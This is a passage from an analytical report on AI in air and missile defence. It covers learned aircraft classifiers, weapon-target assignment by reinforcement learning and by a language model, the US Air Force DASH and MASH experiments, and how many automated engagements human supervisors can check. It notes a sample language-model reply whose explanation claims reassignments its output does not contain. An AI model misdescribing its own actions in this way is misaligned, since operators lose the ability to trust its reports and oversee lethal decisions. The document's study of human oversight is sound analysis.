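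Developers can build this assumption into the purpose of a system. *A new method and information system based on artificial intelligence* proposes using speed, height and radar reflection to identify unknown aircraft. It defines these as aircraft that do not want to reveal their identity, although some simply have faulty equipment. Published tests can easily miss this problem because they use complete data. Tennebø's tracks had no missing values, and Bhutia and colleagues assumed that all measurements were available and synchronised.

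Labels can be wrong as well. If developers had kept the Vincennes crew's label for Flight 655, the model would have learned to treat an airliner's climb as a sign of a fighter. Testing it against labels from the same source would then have counted this mistake as correct. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024) raises a related problem with aircraft photographs, describing classifiers' accuracy of up to 99 per cent on a noisy collection of images as a "false promise". Checking labels against flight plans, transponder records and later investigations would help, though it takes time and may leave few usable examples, as it did for Tennebø.

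### One model on every ship

If two ships used unrelated models that each mislabelled one airliner in 100, both would mislabel the same airliner about once in 10,000 cases. If they use copies of one model and receive the same track, they make the same errors, so both mislabel one airliner in 100. Adding a third ship with the same model and track does not lower that rate.

Combining different types of model helps less than one might expect if they learn from the same data. Bhutia and colleagues tested three models, which were right on 81, 76 and 74 per cent of samples. Combining them by a standard rule gave 84 per cent. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. A vote is not quite the same as this rule, but the small gain suggests that the models often failed on the same tracks. All three had learned from simulated bombers and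 airliners with almost identical movements.

An adversary may also try to influence what sensors report, and an input that misleads one copy of a model will mislead the other copies. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a project for the US Navy, explored training several different models on the same data and comparing them. If the models disagree, a crew could treat that as a reason to look again. Agreement is weaker evidence that an identification is correct, because the models may all make the same mistake.

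Copying a model to every ship also gives crews consistent labels and means a correction can reach them all. The best arrangement may therefore be one main model with a check that relies on different evidence, such as a flight plan.

### The case for learned models

Fixed rules also misclassified friendly aircraft, as Patriot's did in 2003. A rule compares a measurement with a limit, but different classes of object can have similar measurements. Tennebø explains that when the limits for two classes overlap, the class the software assigns can depend on the order in which it checks them. A learned model can weigh all the measurements together.

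On his recordings, Saab's rules were right on 85.2 per cent of tracks in six classes, while the best learned model was right on 98.4 per cent, with about a ninth as many errors. The rules recognised none of the 16 heavy rockets, classifying most as light rockets and giving no answer for the rest. After one second of tracking, one learned model was right on 96.4 per cent of all tracks but only 65 per cent of the heavy rockets.

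The comparison has weaknesses. The learned models had trained on tracks from the same firings, while Saab had based its rules on general knowledge of the weapons. Tennebø also tuned the best model on tracks that he later used to score it, although an untuned model reached 97.9 per cent. The rules could also answer "None", but this explains little of the gap because it applied to only 57 tracks. Without those, the rules would have been right on about 87 per cent.

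Learned models could also help prevent misidentifications like those that killed the passengers of Flights 655 and 752. Both aircraft were climbing away from a civil airport, and developers have recordings of many flights that did the same. A model can check height and speed every second, and it is unaffected by fear or by a colleague's false report. Bodenmüller points out that modern systems follow thousands of objects, far more than an operator can examine. Software will therefore have to label most tracks, and the practical decision is which kind of software to use.

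This is a strong argument for using learned models to recognise civil and friendly aircraft, where examples are plentiful, but a weaker one for using them to recognise attackers. Engineers can write a rule for a new missile from its known speed and height before anyone has recorded one in flight, while a model needs examples or a trustworthy simulation.

### The comparison that would decide

A fair test would run the existing rules, the statistical process and the learned model on the same real tracks, recorded at places and times that none of the developers had used. It would include silent transponders, misaligned radars and crowded civil airspace. The results should give the errors for each class separately, especially how often each method labels an airliner or a friendly jet hostile, and apply them to realistic numbers of hostile tracks. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for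 the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), a method for comparing commercial systems that detect and identify drones, is a useful template because it treats an object's type, allegiance and behaviour as separate questions. Crews should then use each method in trials, since a more accurate label may not lead to better decisions.

Testers can measure how often a model mislabels airliners more easily than how often it misses attacking missiles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it mislabels fewer than one airliner in 1,000, they would need it to label about 3,000 varied airliner tracks without a mistake, and those tracks are fairly easy to collect. The same proof for attacking missiles would need 3,000 real attacks, and Patriot crews faced nine in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war. Tests of missed attacks will therefore depend on simulation and trial firings.

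No such comparison for aircraft appears to be public. Tennebø's comes closest, but it concerns artillery and involved no crews. Bhutia and colleagues could not compare their method directly with earlier ones because there is no shared public set of tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for proof of improvement over existing systems, which could lead to part of this test. However, as Military Times describes the request, a bidder could meet it with software that is faster and more accurate on average but still confuses airliners with missiles.

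## Learned models that recommend engagements

Even if every label is correct, someone must still decide which interceptor to assign to each threat. Software has recommended these assignments for decades, and developers are now trying learned models. The public evidence on these models comes from simulations and staff experiments, not air battles.

### The assignment problem and its values

Weapon-target assignment has a standard mathematical form that dates from the 1950s. The software searches for the assignment that gives the smallest value of

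Σₖ *V*ₖ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢₖ *x*ᵢₖ)

- *k* numbers the threats and *i* numbers the interceptors.
- *V*ₖ is the value of threat *k*, meaning the harm it would do if it got through.
- *p*ᵢₖ is the probability that interceptor *i* destroys threat *k*.
- *x*ᵢₖ is 1 if interceptor *i* goes to threat *k* and 0 if it does not. Each interceptor can go to only one threat.
- Π multiplies a threat's chances of surviving each interceptor, which gives its chance of surviving them all. Σ adds up the results for all the threats.

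A second interceptor fired at the same threat reduces its chance of survival by less than the first does, because the survival probabilities multiply. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success, the first cuts the threat's chance of survival from 100 to 30 per cent, and the second cuts it from 30 to 9 per cent.

Suppose one missile is heading for a radar, another for a power station and a third for a housing estate. The defence has two interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping whichever missile it is fired at. The table gives the expected harm under three sets of values, with the lowest figure for each set in bold.

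| What the interceptors protect | Radar 10, power station 6, housing 5 | Radar 10, power station 6, housing 7 | Radar 30, power station 6, housing 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and power station | **9.8** | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| Radar and housing | 10.5 | **11.1** | 17.1 |
| Power station and housing | 13.3 | 13.9 | 33.9 |
| Radar only, with both interceptors | 11.9 | 13.9 | **15.7** |

The missiles and interceptors are the same throughout, but the best allocation of interceptors changes with the value assigned to each site. Raising the value of the housing from 5 to 7 moves an interceptor from the power station to the housing. Tripling the value of the radar then leaves both other sites undefended. No calculation can determine whether the housing is worth 5 or 7, so a person has to decide, preferably before an attack.

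### From exact methods to reinforcement learning

If any interceptor can go to any threat, ten interceptors and ten threats allow ten billion assignments, and twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) reviews the usual methods for choosing among them. The Hungarian method of 1955 quickly finds the best one-to-one pairing if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the pairs. Mixed-integer programming can also handle limits such as launcher capacity, but it slows down rapidly as the problem grows. In auction methods, the interceptors' computers exchange bids for targets. These methods need no central computer but do not guarantee the best answer.

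A simple sum does not reflect that a second interceptor sent to the same target adds less value than the first. Unless another rule spreads the interceptors out, each goes to the target with the lowest cost for it, and several may go to the same target. The cost formula that Autenrieb and Ostermann print also adds a target's threat level to the cost of engaging it. A solver using the formula as printed would therefore avoid the most dangerous targets, given a choice. This may be an error in the paper, and their own model does not use the formula, but a solver would apply such an error without warning.

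In reinforcement learning, a program makes choices in a simulated raid, receives a score, and adjusts its choices over many attempts to improve the score. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained such a program to direct four guns against 50 drones. The guns protected three zones, valued at 2, 5 and 10. The program lost points only when a drone hit a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value.

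Over 500 simulated raids, the learned program let through an average of 40.7 per cent of the possible damage, compared with 52.1 per cent for a hand-written rule, a reduction of 22 per cent. However, the learned program also had more information. The rule ranks drones by their explosive power and their distance from the zones. It ignores the drones' speed and where the guns are pointing, which affects how long the guns take to turn to a target. The learned program receives the guns' angles and the drones' recent positions, from which it can infer the drones' speed. A rule that used the same information might close part of the gap.

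Palmas writes that the program learned to use "sacrificial zones" to shield more valuable ones. This behaviour follows from the values he assigned to the zones, and it would matter a great deal if the zone worth 2 contained people's homes.

Palmas intends the program as a decision aid, with an operator who approves or changes its recommendations, but no human took part in his simulation. Even the slowest drones in it could reach a zone by a direct path in about 20 seconds, which would leave an operator almost no time to check the targets chosen for four guns.

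### A language model as planner

Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. At each decision, their software described the situation in text, including distances, closing speeds, threat levels, the priorities of the defended sites and the previous assignment. The model returned a list of target numbers, one for each interceptor, in one to two seconds. If its output was repeatedly unusable, a classical solver would take over.

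The one simulated scenario reported had ten interceptors, already in the air, facing ten targets flying straight at three sites. The interceptors hit all ten targets in time. The classical methods did about as well, and no human took part.

This is weak evidence that the language model can plan. In the published algorithm, the Hungarian method supplies the first assignment, although the text also allows a random one. The prompt then instructs the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. Since the targets never manoeuvred, a program that repeated a good first assignment might have done equally well.

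According to the paper, an advantage of using the language model is that nobody has to set weights in the cost formula. But the prompt still contains a numerical priority for each site, and a person has to set those values. The model determines only how to weigh those priorities against distance and time. A commander could read and dispute that weighting in a formula before an attack, but could only infer it from the language model's answers.

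### What the Air Force measured in DASH and MASH

The US Air Force has tested recommendation tools in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). A larger version, called MASH, combined several tools. Unnamed companies and a military software team built the tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room, used them in simulated operations. The official accounts do not describe the algorithms, so it is unclear how many of the tools used learned models.

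Most of the tasks involved planning, such as organising an airstrike, and allowed far more time than a missile defence crew would have. However, the weapons available in the second DASH included Army missile defence batteries and Navy destroyers, and one problem in the third was to protect a drifting ship.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With or by the tools | Usable options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
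| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up full plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked decisions | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint Air Force and Space Force crew | No figure | No figure | No figure |

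AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* dates the first DASH to April 2025. The Air Force claimed that the tools there made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the speed figures for DASH 2, which imply that the tools produced each option 400 times faster than people did. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the series, gave a sixteen-fold increase in speed. His figure may include more of the process, but neither account explains the difference.

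The number of options matters more than the exact speed to anyone who has to check the results. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One person would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each.

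The same release says that the software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, which means about 90 of every 300 options would be unusable. A single correction "would have raised" the valid share to more than 90 per cent, but the release does not report a test of the corrected version.

Claude was more cautious than the release, saying that some options would not work because the tools had left out necessary factors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Breaking Defense calls the errors subtle, while TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*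 describes "bad or nonsensical options". Subtle errors are the greater concern, because an operator needs more expertise and time to find them. Claude blamed the errors on developers having two weeks to write the software, and expected people to check the options "for the foreseeable future".

The 97 per cent in DASH 3 comes from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It is the best tool's result, while the 48 per cent is people's typical performance. The release gives no figure for the other tools, or for plans that people made with a tool's help, which would be the most informative figure about human oversight.

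Ohlund raised further reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their training, about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and an hour to work. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read them. Nobody used real performance data, which are classified. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

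DASH 3 was also a poor test of the weather error that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The high score therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the error.

Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team completed five or six tasks with MASH in the time that one had taken a week earlier. A week's practice may explain some of the gain. The developers were also using the operators' comments to improve the tools during the event, so the results may not carry over to a scenario that the developers have not seen.

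Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the MASH data was "ongoing". A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) gives July as the date of the next DASH. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the Air Force built the framework to let successful tools move to classified networks for operational use, but gives no figures for speed or usable options.

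### Where recommendations go wrong

An optimiser ignores anything its objective leaves out. The standard formula treats every track as a threat, and Palmas's simulation contains no friendly aircraft. A track with an 80 per cent chance of being hostile falls below the 90 per cent firing threshold used earlier, but a formula that treats it as hostile could still recommend a shot. Software can recommend holding fire only if its objective includes the harm of killing a friend and it receives the uncertainty of the identification along with the label.

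An objective can also leave out future threats. Against a single threat that would cause 10 units of harm, a second interceptor reduces the expected harm from 3 units to 0.9, a gain of 2.1. If there is an even chance that another such threat will arrive before the crew can reload, keeping the second interceptor for it reduces expected harm by 3.5 units. A formula that counts only the threats now in the air will still recommend using both interceptors. Autenrieb and Ostermann's prompt requires every interceptor to have a target, so none can be held in reserve.

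A learned program may also depend on details of its simulator. Palmas claims that his program adapts to new layouts without retraining, but his tests changed only the drones and left the zones and the four guns where they had been in training. He lists work with human operators and a live trial as future steps.

His program also never trained with a broken gun, because every gun in the simulation is ready, firing or recharging. Losing one unit can make the plan for the others a poor one. In the example with the radar worth 10, the power station 6 and the housing 5, the best plan uses one interceptor to protect the radar and the other to protect the power station. If the battery defending the radar breaks down, the expected harm rises from 9.8 to 16.8. Using the remaining interceptor to protect the radar instead would reduce it to 14, but the software can recommend that only if its input includes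 the breakdown.

Both batteries may also work but lose contact with each other. If each battery's software then calculates as if that battery were alone, both will defend the radar and neither will defend the power station. This raises the expected harm from 9.8 to 11.9. Each crew sees a sensible recommendation, and only someone who sees both can tell that they conflict. The Hungarian method prevents this only if a central computer issues the assignment or every unit calculates it from the same data.

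A separate program can count the interceptors assigned to each threat and flag any threat without one. Autenrieb and Ostermann include such a check but relax it when there are fewer interceptors than threats, because every plan would then fail it. The program could still show the operator which threats have no interceptor assigned.

An explanation can misdescribe the assignment it accompanies. A sample reply in the same paper repeats the previous assignment, yet the sentence below it begins, "Reassigned I4 and I8". The sample is an illustration, not a recorded answer, but it shows a design weakness. The software reads the list of numbers without comparing it with the explanation, so it would accept this reply. An operator who read only the sentence would believe that two interceptors had new targets.

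A language model's explanation is generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the numbers. DefenseScoop reported that the tools in DASH 2 often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. This helps only if the reasons raise confidence more in good options than in bad ones. Ordinary software can explain changes to an assignment better than a language model can, by comparing the old and new lists and displaying the differences.

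### Choosing from a ranked list

Ohlund wants the tools to give commanders a "menu of decisions", so a person still chooses, but only from the options on the menu. With the radar worth 10, the power station 6 and the housing 5, the three best plans are to protect the radar and the power station, the radar and the housing, or the radar alone with both interceptors. All three fire at the track heading for the radar. If that track is a friendly jet with a broken transponder, an operator who picks any of the three plans will fire at it, however carefully he compares them. To save the jet, he has to reject all three while the display prompts him to choose one.

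Linking several tools narrows the choice further. In MASH, one tool listed possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for each action, and a third built plans around those pairs. If the list of actions omits a second identification check, no later tool will add it. Errors also accumulate. If three tools were each right 97 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent and uncorrected, the final plan would be right 91 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent each, it would be right only 34 per cent of the time.

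A list can also broaden an operator's thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would normally send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but that DASH 2 had made him consider satellites, which would not put a crew at risk. The tools may therefore help most where operators know little about the available weapons, but those operators are also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that he prefers to keep the uses narrow at first, so that operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the answer should look like.

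The published accounts of DASH and MASH do not measure how often operators looked beyond the list. An experiment could measure this by leaving the best option off some lists and counting how many operators found it. Developers could meanwhile include "hold fire" and "check identity again" among the options, and show how close the scores are. In the example, the two best plans score 9.8 and 10.5, and their order reverses if the value assigned to the housing is raised from 5 to more than 6. A display that shows only "first" and "second" hides how much the order depends on that value.

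## Supervising many engagements at once

A supervisor who has a few minutes can question a recommended engagement. But in a large raid, recommendations may arrive faster than operators can read them, so a commander has to decide beforehand what happens to the ones nobody has checked.

### Larger raids and one command system

In 2003 Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missile attacks in a month. On one night in April 2024, Iran launched more than 120 ballistic missiles, about 170 drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel, by the Israeli military's count. Russia began sending large numbers of one-way attack drones against Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and the Ukrainian air force counted more than 800 on one night in September 2025. The war with Iran in 2026 also brought raids on the Gulf states.

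Supervisors are more likely to be overloaded when attackers arrive together, or when a few people supervise the engagements of an entire network. A large attack spread over many hours may overload no one. If 800 drones arrived evenly over ten hours, a whole country would face about 80 an hour, and many separate crews could share them.

The United States is planning a network of that kind. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, would defend the country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles with sensors and interceptors on the ground and in orbit. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told the Senate that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein, 2026, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*). He expects to complete a first stage by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up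 Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that officials showed companies an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" for the system in August 2025 but did not say what it would mean in practice. One attendee said the planners want AI because existing defences expect perhaps a dozen missiles from North Korea or Iran, while Russia or China could send hundreds, more than people could sort through quickly enough.

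### What the commanders have said about the human role

In April 2026 Guetlein promised a "layered, integrated, and automated" shield, according to Edwards (2026) in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*. In his Senate statement that month, he did not mention who would approve engagements. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, wants to replace isolated systems that depend on human-speed decisions with a network that responds in milliseconds, according to a paraphrase in La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

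Guetlein was more specific on 14 September, saying that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop", and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote these remarks and agree that no chain of command could approve thousands of engagements one by one. But they object that Guetlein describes "a slider without deciding who moves it".

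Some people outside the command would go further. Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told a conference that the human should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and that this could cut the crew from a dozen to "two men in a can". Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, argues that there is so little time available that battle management must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Wald's firm has a commercial interest in the change because it sells AI services to the Pentagon, though that does not make his point about time wrong.

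The roles of the people who would supervise Golden Dome are not yet settled. In October 2026 officials had not yet defined the roles of its three main operations centres, according to Executive Gov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that the Army planned to start its own preparations by defining what operators do at each terminal. Hawley found that nobody had done this for Patriot.

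### Forty recommendations in four minutes

A crew can quickly run out of time to check recommendations. Suppose 40 recommendations arrive in 4 minutes, and each of three supervisors needs 20 seconds per check. Each supervisor can complete 12 checks in those 4 minutes, so together they can check 36, leaving four unchecked.

This result is optimistic because it assumes that all three supervisors work without pausing and never pick the same track. If finding the next track and recalling its history adds 5 seconds, each supervisor completes nine checks, which leaves 13 recommendations unchecked. If two people must agree on every engagement, the original 36 checks cover 18 tracks. Wald's crew of two could check 24 tracks at 20 seconds each.

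The crew also falls further behind the longer the raid lasts. Ten recommendations arrive every minute and the three supervisors can check nine, so the backlog grows by one a minute.

Queues form even when a crew has enough time on average. Suppose one supervisor takes exactly 20 seconds per check and recommendations arrive at random moments. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

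| Recommendations per minute | Share of the time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 2.1 | 70% | 23 seconds |
| 2.7 | 90% | 90 seconds |
| 2.85 | 95% | 190 seconds |

A short-range ballistic missile covers its last 100 km in about 97 seconds. A supervisor who is busy 90 per cent of the time would therefore, on average, start checking it just before impact. These averages apply to a long, steady stream of attackers. A short raid gives the queue less time to build up, but attackers that arrive together cause longer waits than those that arrive at random.

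### How many vehicles one person can manage

Research on operators who control several vehicles gives some idea of the limits. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can manage. It is the time a robot can work unattended, divided by the time an operator spends on it at each visit, plus one. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can manage four. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to remember what each robot was doing, the number falls to three.

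In a 2008 study of simulated drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell predicted how many vehicles one person could manage. Including the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent. The main cause of delay was that operators did not notice when a vehicle needed attention.

In the study closest to air defence, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles in flight. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported in 2007 that performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. They suggested that performance declines once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the three supervisors in the example could handle about 25 recommendations in 4 minutes instead of 36.

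Switching between tracks also takes time. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed in 1995 that people respond more slowly just after switching between simple tasks, even when they expect the change and have time to prepare. The delay in such experiments is a fraction of a second, but an operator who returns to an aircraft after checking five others has much more to recall.

One person can supervise many more machines by directing them in groups. In field exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Julie Adams and colleagues found that one commander could supervise more than 100 air and ground robots by assigning tactics to each group. The commander did not have to judge whether each robot had identified an aircraft correctly, so the result does not show that one person could check 100 engagements.

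All of these studies concern vehicles that the operator controls. A neglected drone can often circle until someone attends to it, but an incoming missile keeps approaching, so any delay reduces the time left to respond. The limits for air defence may therefore be lower, and this research does not directly give a safe number of tracks per supervisor.

### The errors that supervisors miss

If supervisors do check every recommendation, the expected number of errors they miss is

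*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong ones that the supervisors catch. With 500 recommendations, 1 per cent wrong and 60 per cent caught, this gives 500 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 2. The catch rate may be too high. The students in Skitka's flight simulator caught only about 35 per cent of wrong instructions, which would leave more than three errors.

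The supervisors can also make errors. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of the 495 correct recommendations, about ten attackers will go without an interceptor.

Three people dividing the work need about 56 minutes to check 500 recommendations for 20 seconds each. In half that time, they can check half of the recommendations for 20 seconds each or all of them for 10 seconds each. Checking half leaves an average of 3.5 errors, with 2.5 in the unchecked half and one missed in the checked half. Ten-second checks do better only if they catch more than 30 per cent of the errors.

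Supervisors may well catch fewer wrong labels if the time for each check is halved from 20 seconds to 10. A supervisor might spend the first 8 seconds finding the track and reading its label. A 20-second check then leaves 12 seconds to compare the label with the flight plan, the altitude trend and a new IFF reply, while a 10-second check leaves only 2. Halving the check would therefore remove five-sixths of the time for discovering that the label is wrong.

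The formula also understates the risk when one fault causes several errors. Suppose all five wrong recommendations come from a misaligned radar. If supervisors had an independent 60 per cent chance of catching each one, they would miss all five in about 1 raid in 100 (0.4⁵). But the five tracks show the same false evidence, so someone who accepts one may accept them all. If the supervisors always judge the five alike, they still miss two per raid on average, but they miss all five in 40 raids in 100.

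The average number missed is likely to rise too, because the five errors may appear in the same minute and overload the crew. The false evidence may also be harder to question when five tracks agree. But a supervisor who finds the common cause can stop the remaining errors. If the tracks arrive one at a time and the crew, after catching the first error, holds every engagement that depends on the radar, the expected number missed falls from 2 to about 0.7. To do this, the crew needs a display that shows which radar each recommendation relies on.

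### Approving each engagement

Individual approval works best when targets are slow and many friendly and civil aircraft are nearby. A drone half an hour away leaves time for another IFF challenge or a visual check by a fighter. Because each shot requires approval, a supervisor who finds a mistake can prevent the shot by withholding approval, and a delay in reviewing an engagement does not put a friendly aircraft at risk of being shot down.

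The arrangement fails when recommendations arrive faster than people can check them. In the example with forty recommendations, four tracks would get no approval. If those tracks are attackers, the delay could kill people on the ground. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* claims that hundreds or even thousands more people in Israel, the Gulf and on American ships would have died in the recent Middle East war without missile defences. The article favours a larger shield, and its figure is an estimate of what might have happened.

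A single weapon that gets through air defences can do serious harm. On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that no one fired an interceptor. They attribute this to a failure to tell the two drones apart, so the attack is not evidence that waiting for approval caused the deaths.

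Delay can also lead to deaths even when the crew eventually approves every shot. Suppose each interceptor has the 70 per cent chance of success used earlier, and the crew has just enough time to fire one, see whether the attacker is still flying and, if so, fire another. If a 20-second check uses up the time for the second shot, the attacker's chance of survival rises from 9 to 30 per cent. Against forty attackers, the expected number that get through rises from 3.6 to 12.

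The benefit of those checks may be small by comparison. If 1 per cent of the forty tracks are friendly and supervisors catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, they save an average of 0.24 friendly aircraft. About 35 more leakers then get through for each friendly aircraft saved. This is the best argument against checking every shot at a fast missile. The argument doesn't apply to a slow drone if the crew has time to check it and still take both shots. It also depends on where the leakers would land, since an airliner may carry 200 people while a missile that falls in open desert may harm nobody.

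### Approving groups or rules

A supervisor can approve one decision that covers many tracks. If forty missiles rise from the same launch area and follow similar paths towards a city, their shared origin and motion are better evidence of what they are than anything a person could learn about one of them in 20 seconds. The supervisor could spend several minutes questioning that evidence instead of confirming forty labels.

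Grouping tracks saves time only if the supervisor can rely on what they have in common instead of checking each one. This fails when a track does not belong in the group, such as a friendly drone flying home beside hostile ones. The hostile tracks would make the friendly drone look more dangerous than it is.

Commanders can also approve a rule before an attack, such as permission to engage any track that rises from a named area, follows a ballistic path and heads for a defended city. They can discuss the rule calmly, test it on recorded traffic and specify where it does not apply. Air defences already do this in part through weapons control statuses, which set the conditions for firing in advance.

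Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend Israel's Home Front Command as an example. There, a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. This is a better argument for preparation than for automatic firing, because a false engagement may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, while a false warning sends people to a shelter unnecessarily.

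A rule fails in cases its writers did not foresee, as Patriot's fixed criteria did with the Tornado in 2003, and a rule that relies on a learned model could fail in the same way. If the rule allows fire at any track the model scores above 0.95, the people who approve it also need to know how often such scores are wrong in current traffic. The rule may also stay in use after the conditions it was written for have changed. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the Golden Dome system could move to American forces overseas, where the traffic would be different.

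Rules also make it harder to say who decided on a particular shot. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that software can act in milliseconds on rules set months earlier, before any accountable person can reconstruct what happened. A record of each rule, its author and the tracks to which the software applied it would help investigators, but it could not reverse a mistaken launch.

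### Letting the system act unless someone objects

A veto arrangement, with people on the loop, works best against a ballistic missile attack, where friendly aircraft are unlikely to resemble the targets and a missed attacker could kill many people. The defence can work without the crew reviewing every track, so supervisors can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

Having operators intervene only in exceptional cases fails when there is too little time for a real check or when nobody is watching, as when a Patriot crew took cover in 2003 and left their rule-based system in automatic mode. Cummings and Mitchell found that this approach did not remove the limit on how many drones operators could manage. The number they predicted still fell by 36 per cent, because operators did not always notice the exceptions.

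ARI, an American AI policy group, proposes giving a human at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that with less time, an operator would approve whatever the system recommends. But if ten tracks appear together, three supervisors have 15 seconds of attention between them in those 5 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per track. Even 5 seconds per track may be long enough to press a button but much too short to find out whether a label is wrong. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, so it would not cover much of missile defence.

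A longer window helps only to the extent that the crew can complete more checks. Suppose 40 tracks appear together and the system will fire at them after 60 seconds. Three supervisors can check nine of them at 20 seconds each, and the system fires at the other 31 without a check. If every shot needed approval, the crew could check the same nine tracks, but the system would not fire at the other 31.

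The better default for those 31 tracks depends on what share are hostile. By the firing-threshold formula in the first section, if 95 per cent are hostile, firing does less harm unless killing a friend is more than 19 times as bad as letting an attacker through. If half are hostile, holding fire does less harm if killing a friend is at all worse than letting an attacker through. A veto can therefore be the better arrangement during a heavy missile raid and the worse one an hour later, when most tracks are aircraft returning to base.

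### Who decides that the threat has accelerated

This is the strongest reason for Guetlein's adjustable automation. Requiring individual approval at all times would be too slow in a mass attack, and permanent automatic fire would be reckless in peacetime. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, also recommend adjustable autonomy, with compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. They want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A large missile attack meets both conditions, so their principle alone does not settle how much autonomy the system should have.

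The adjustment also depends on someone correctly judging the threat of attack. Before the shootdown of Flight 752, for example, Iranian units had received several warnings of cruise missiles. The launcher did not fire automatically, and no learned model is known to have been involved. But if such warnings had moved a system towards automatic fire, humans would have been checking it least when the airliner took off.

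Commanders can reduce this risk by requiring evidence from more than one source before they change the setting, such as launch detections from both satellites and ground radars. They can also limit the change to the type of target and the area under attack. A confirmed ballistic missile raid would then justify automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but would not extend it to an aircraft climbing away from a civil airport. This limit works only if the system can tell aircraft from ballistic missiles, which Patriot crews in 2003 could not assume.

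## Rules on human judgement, 2012 to 2026

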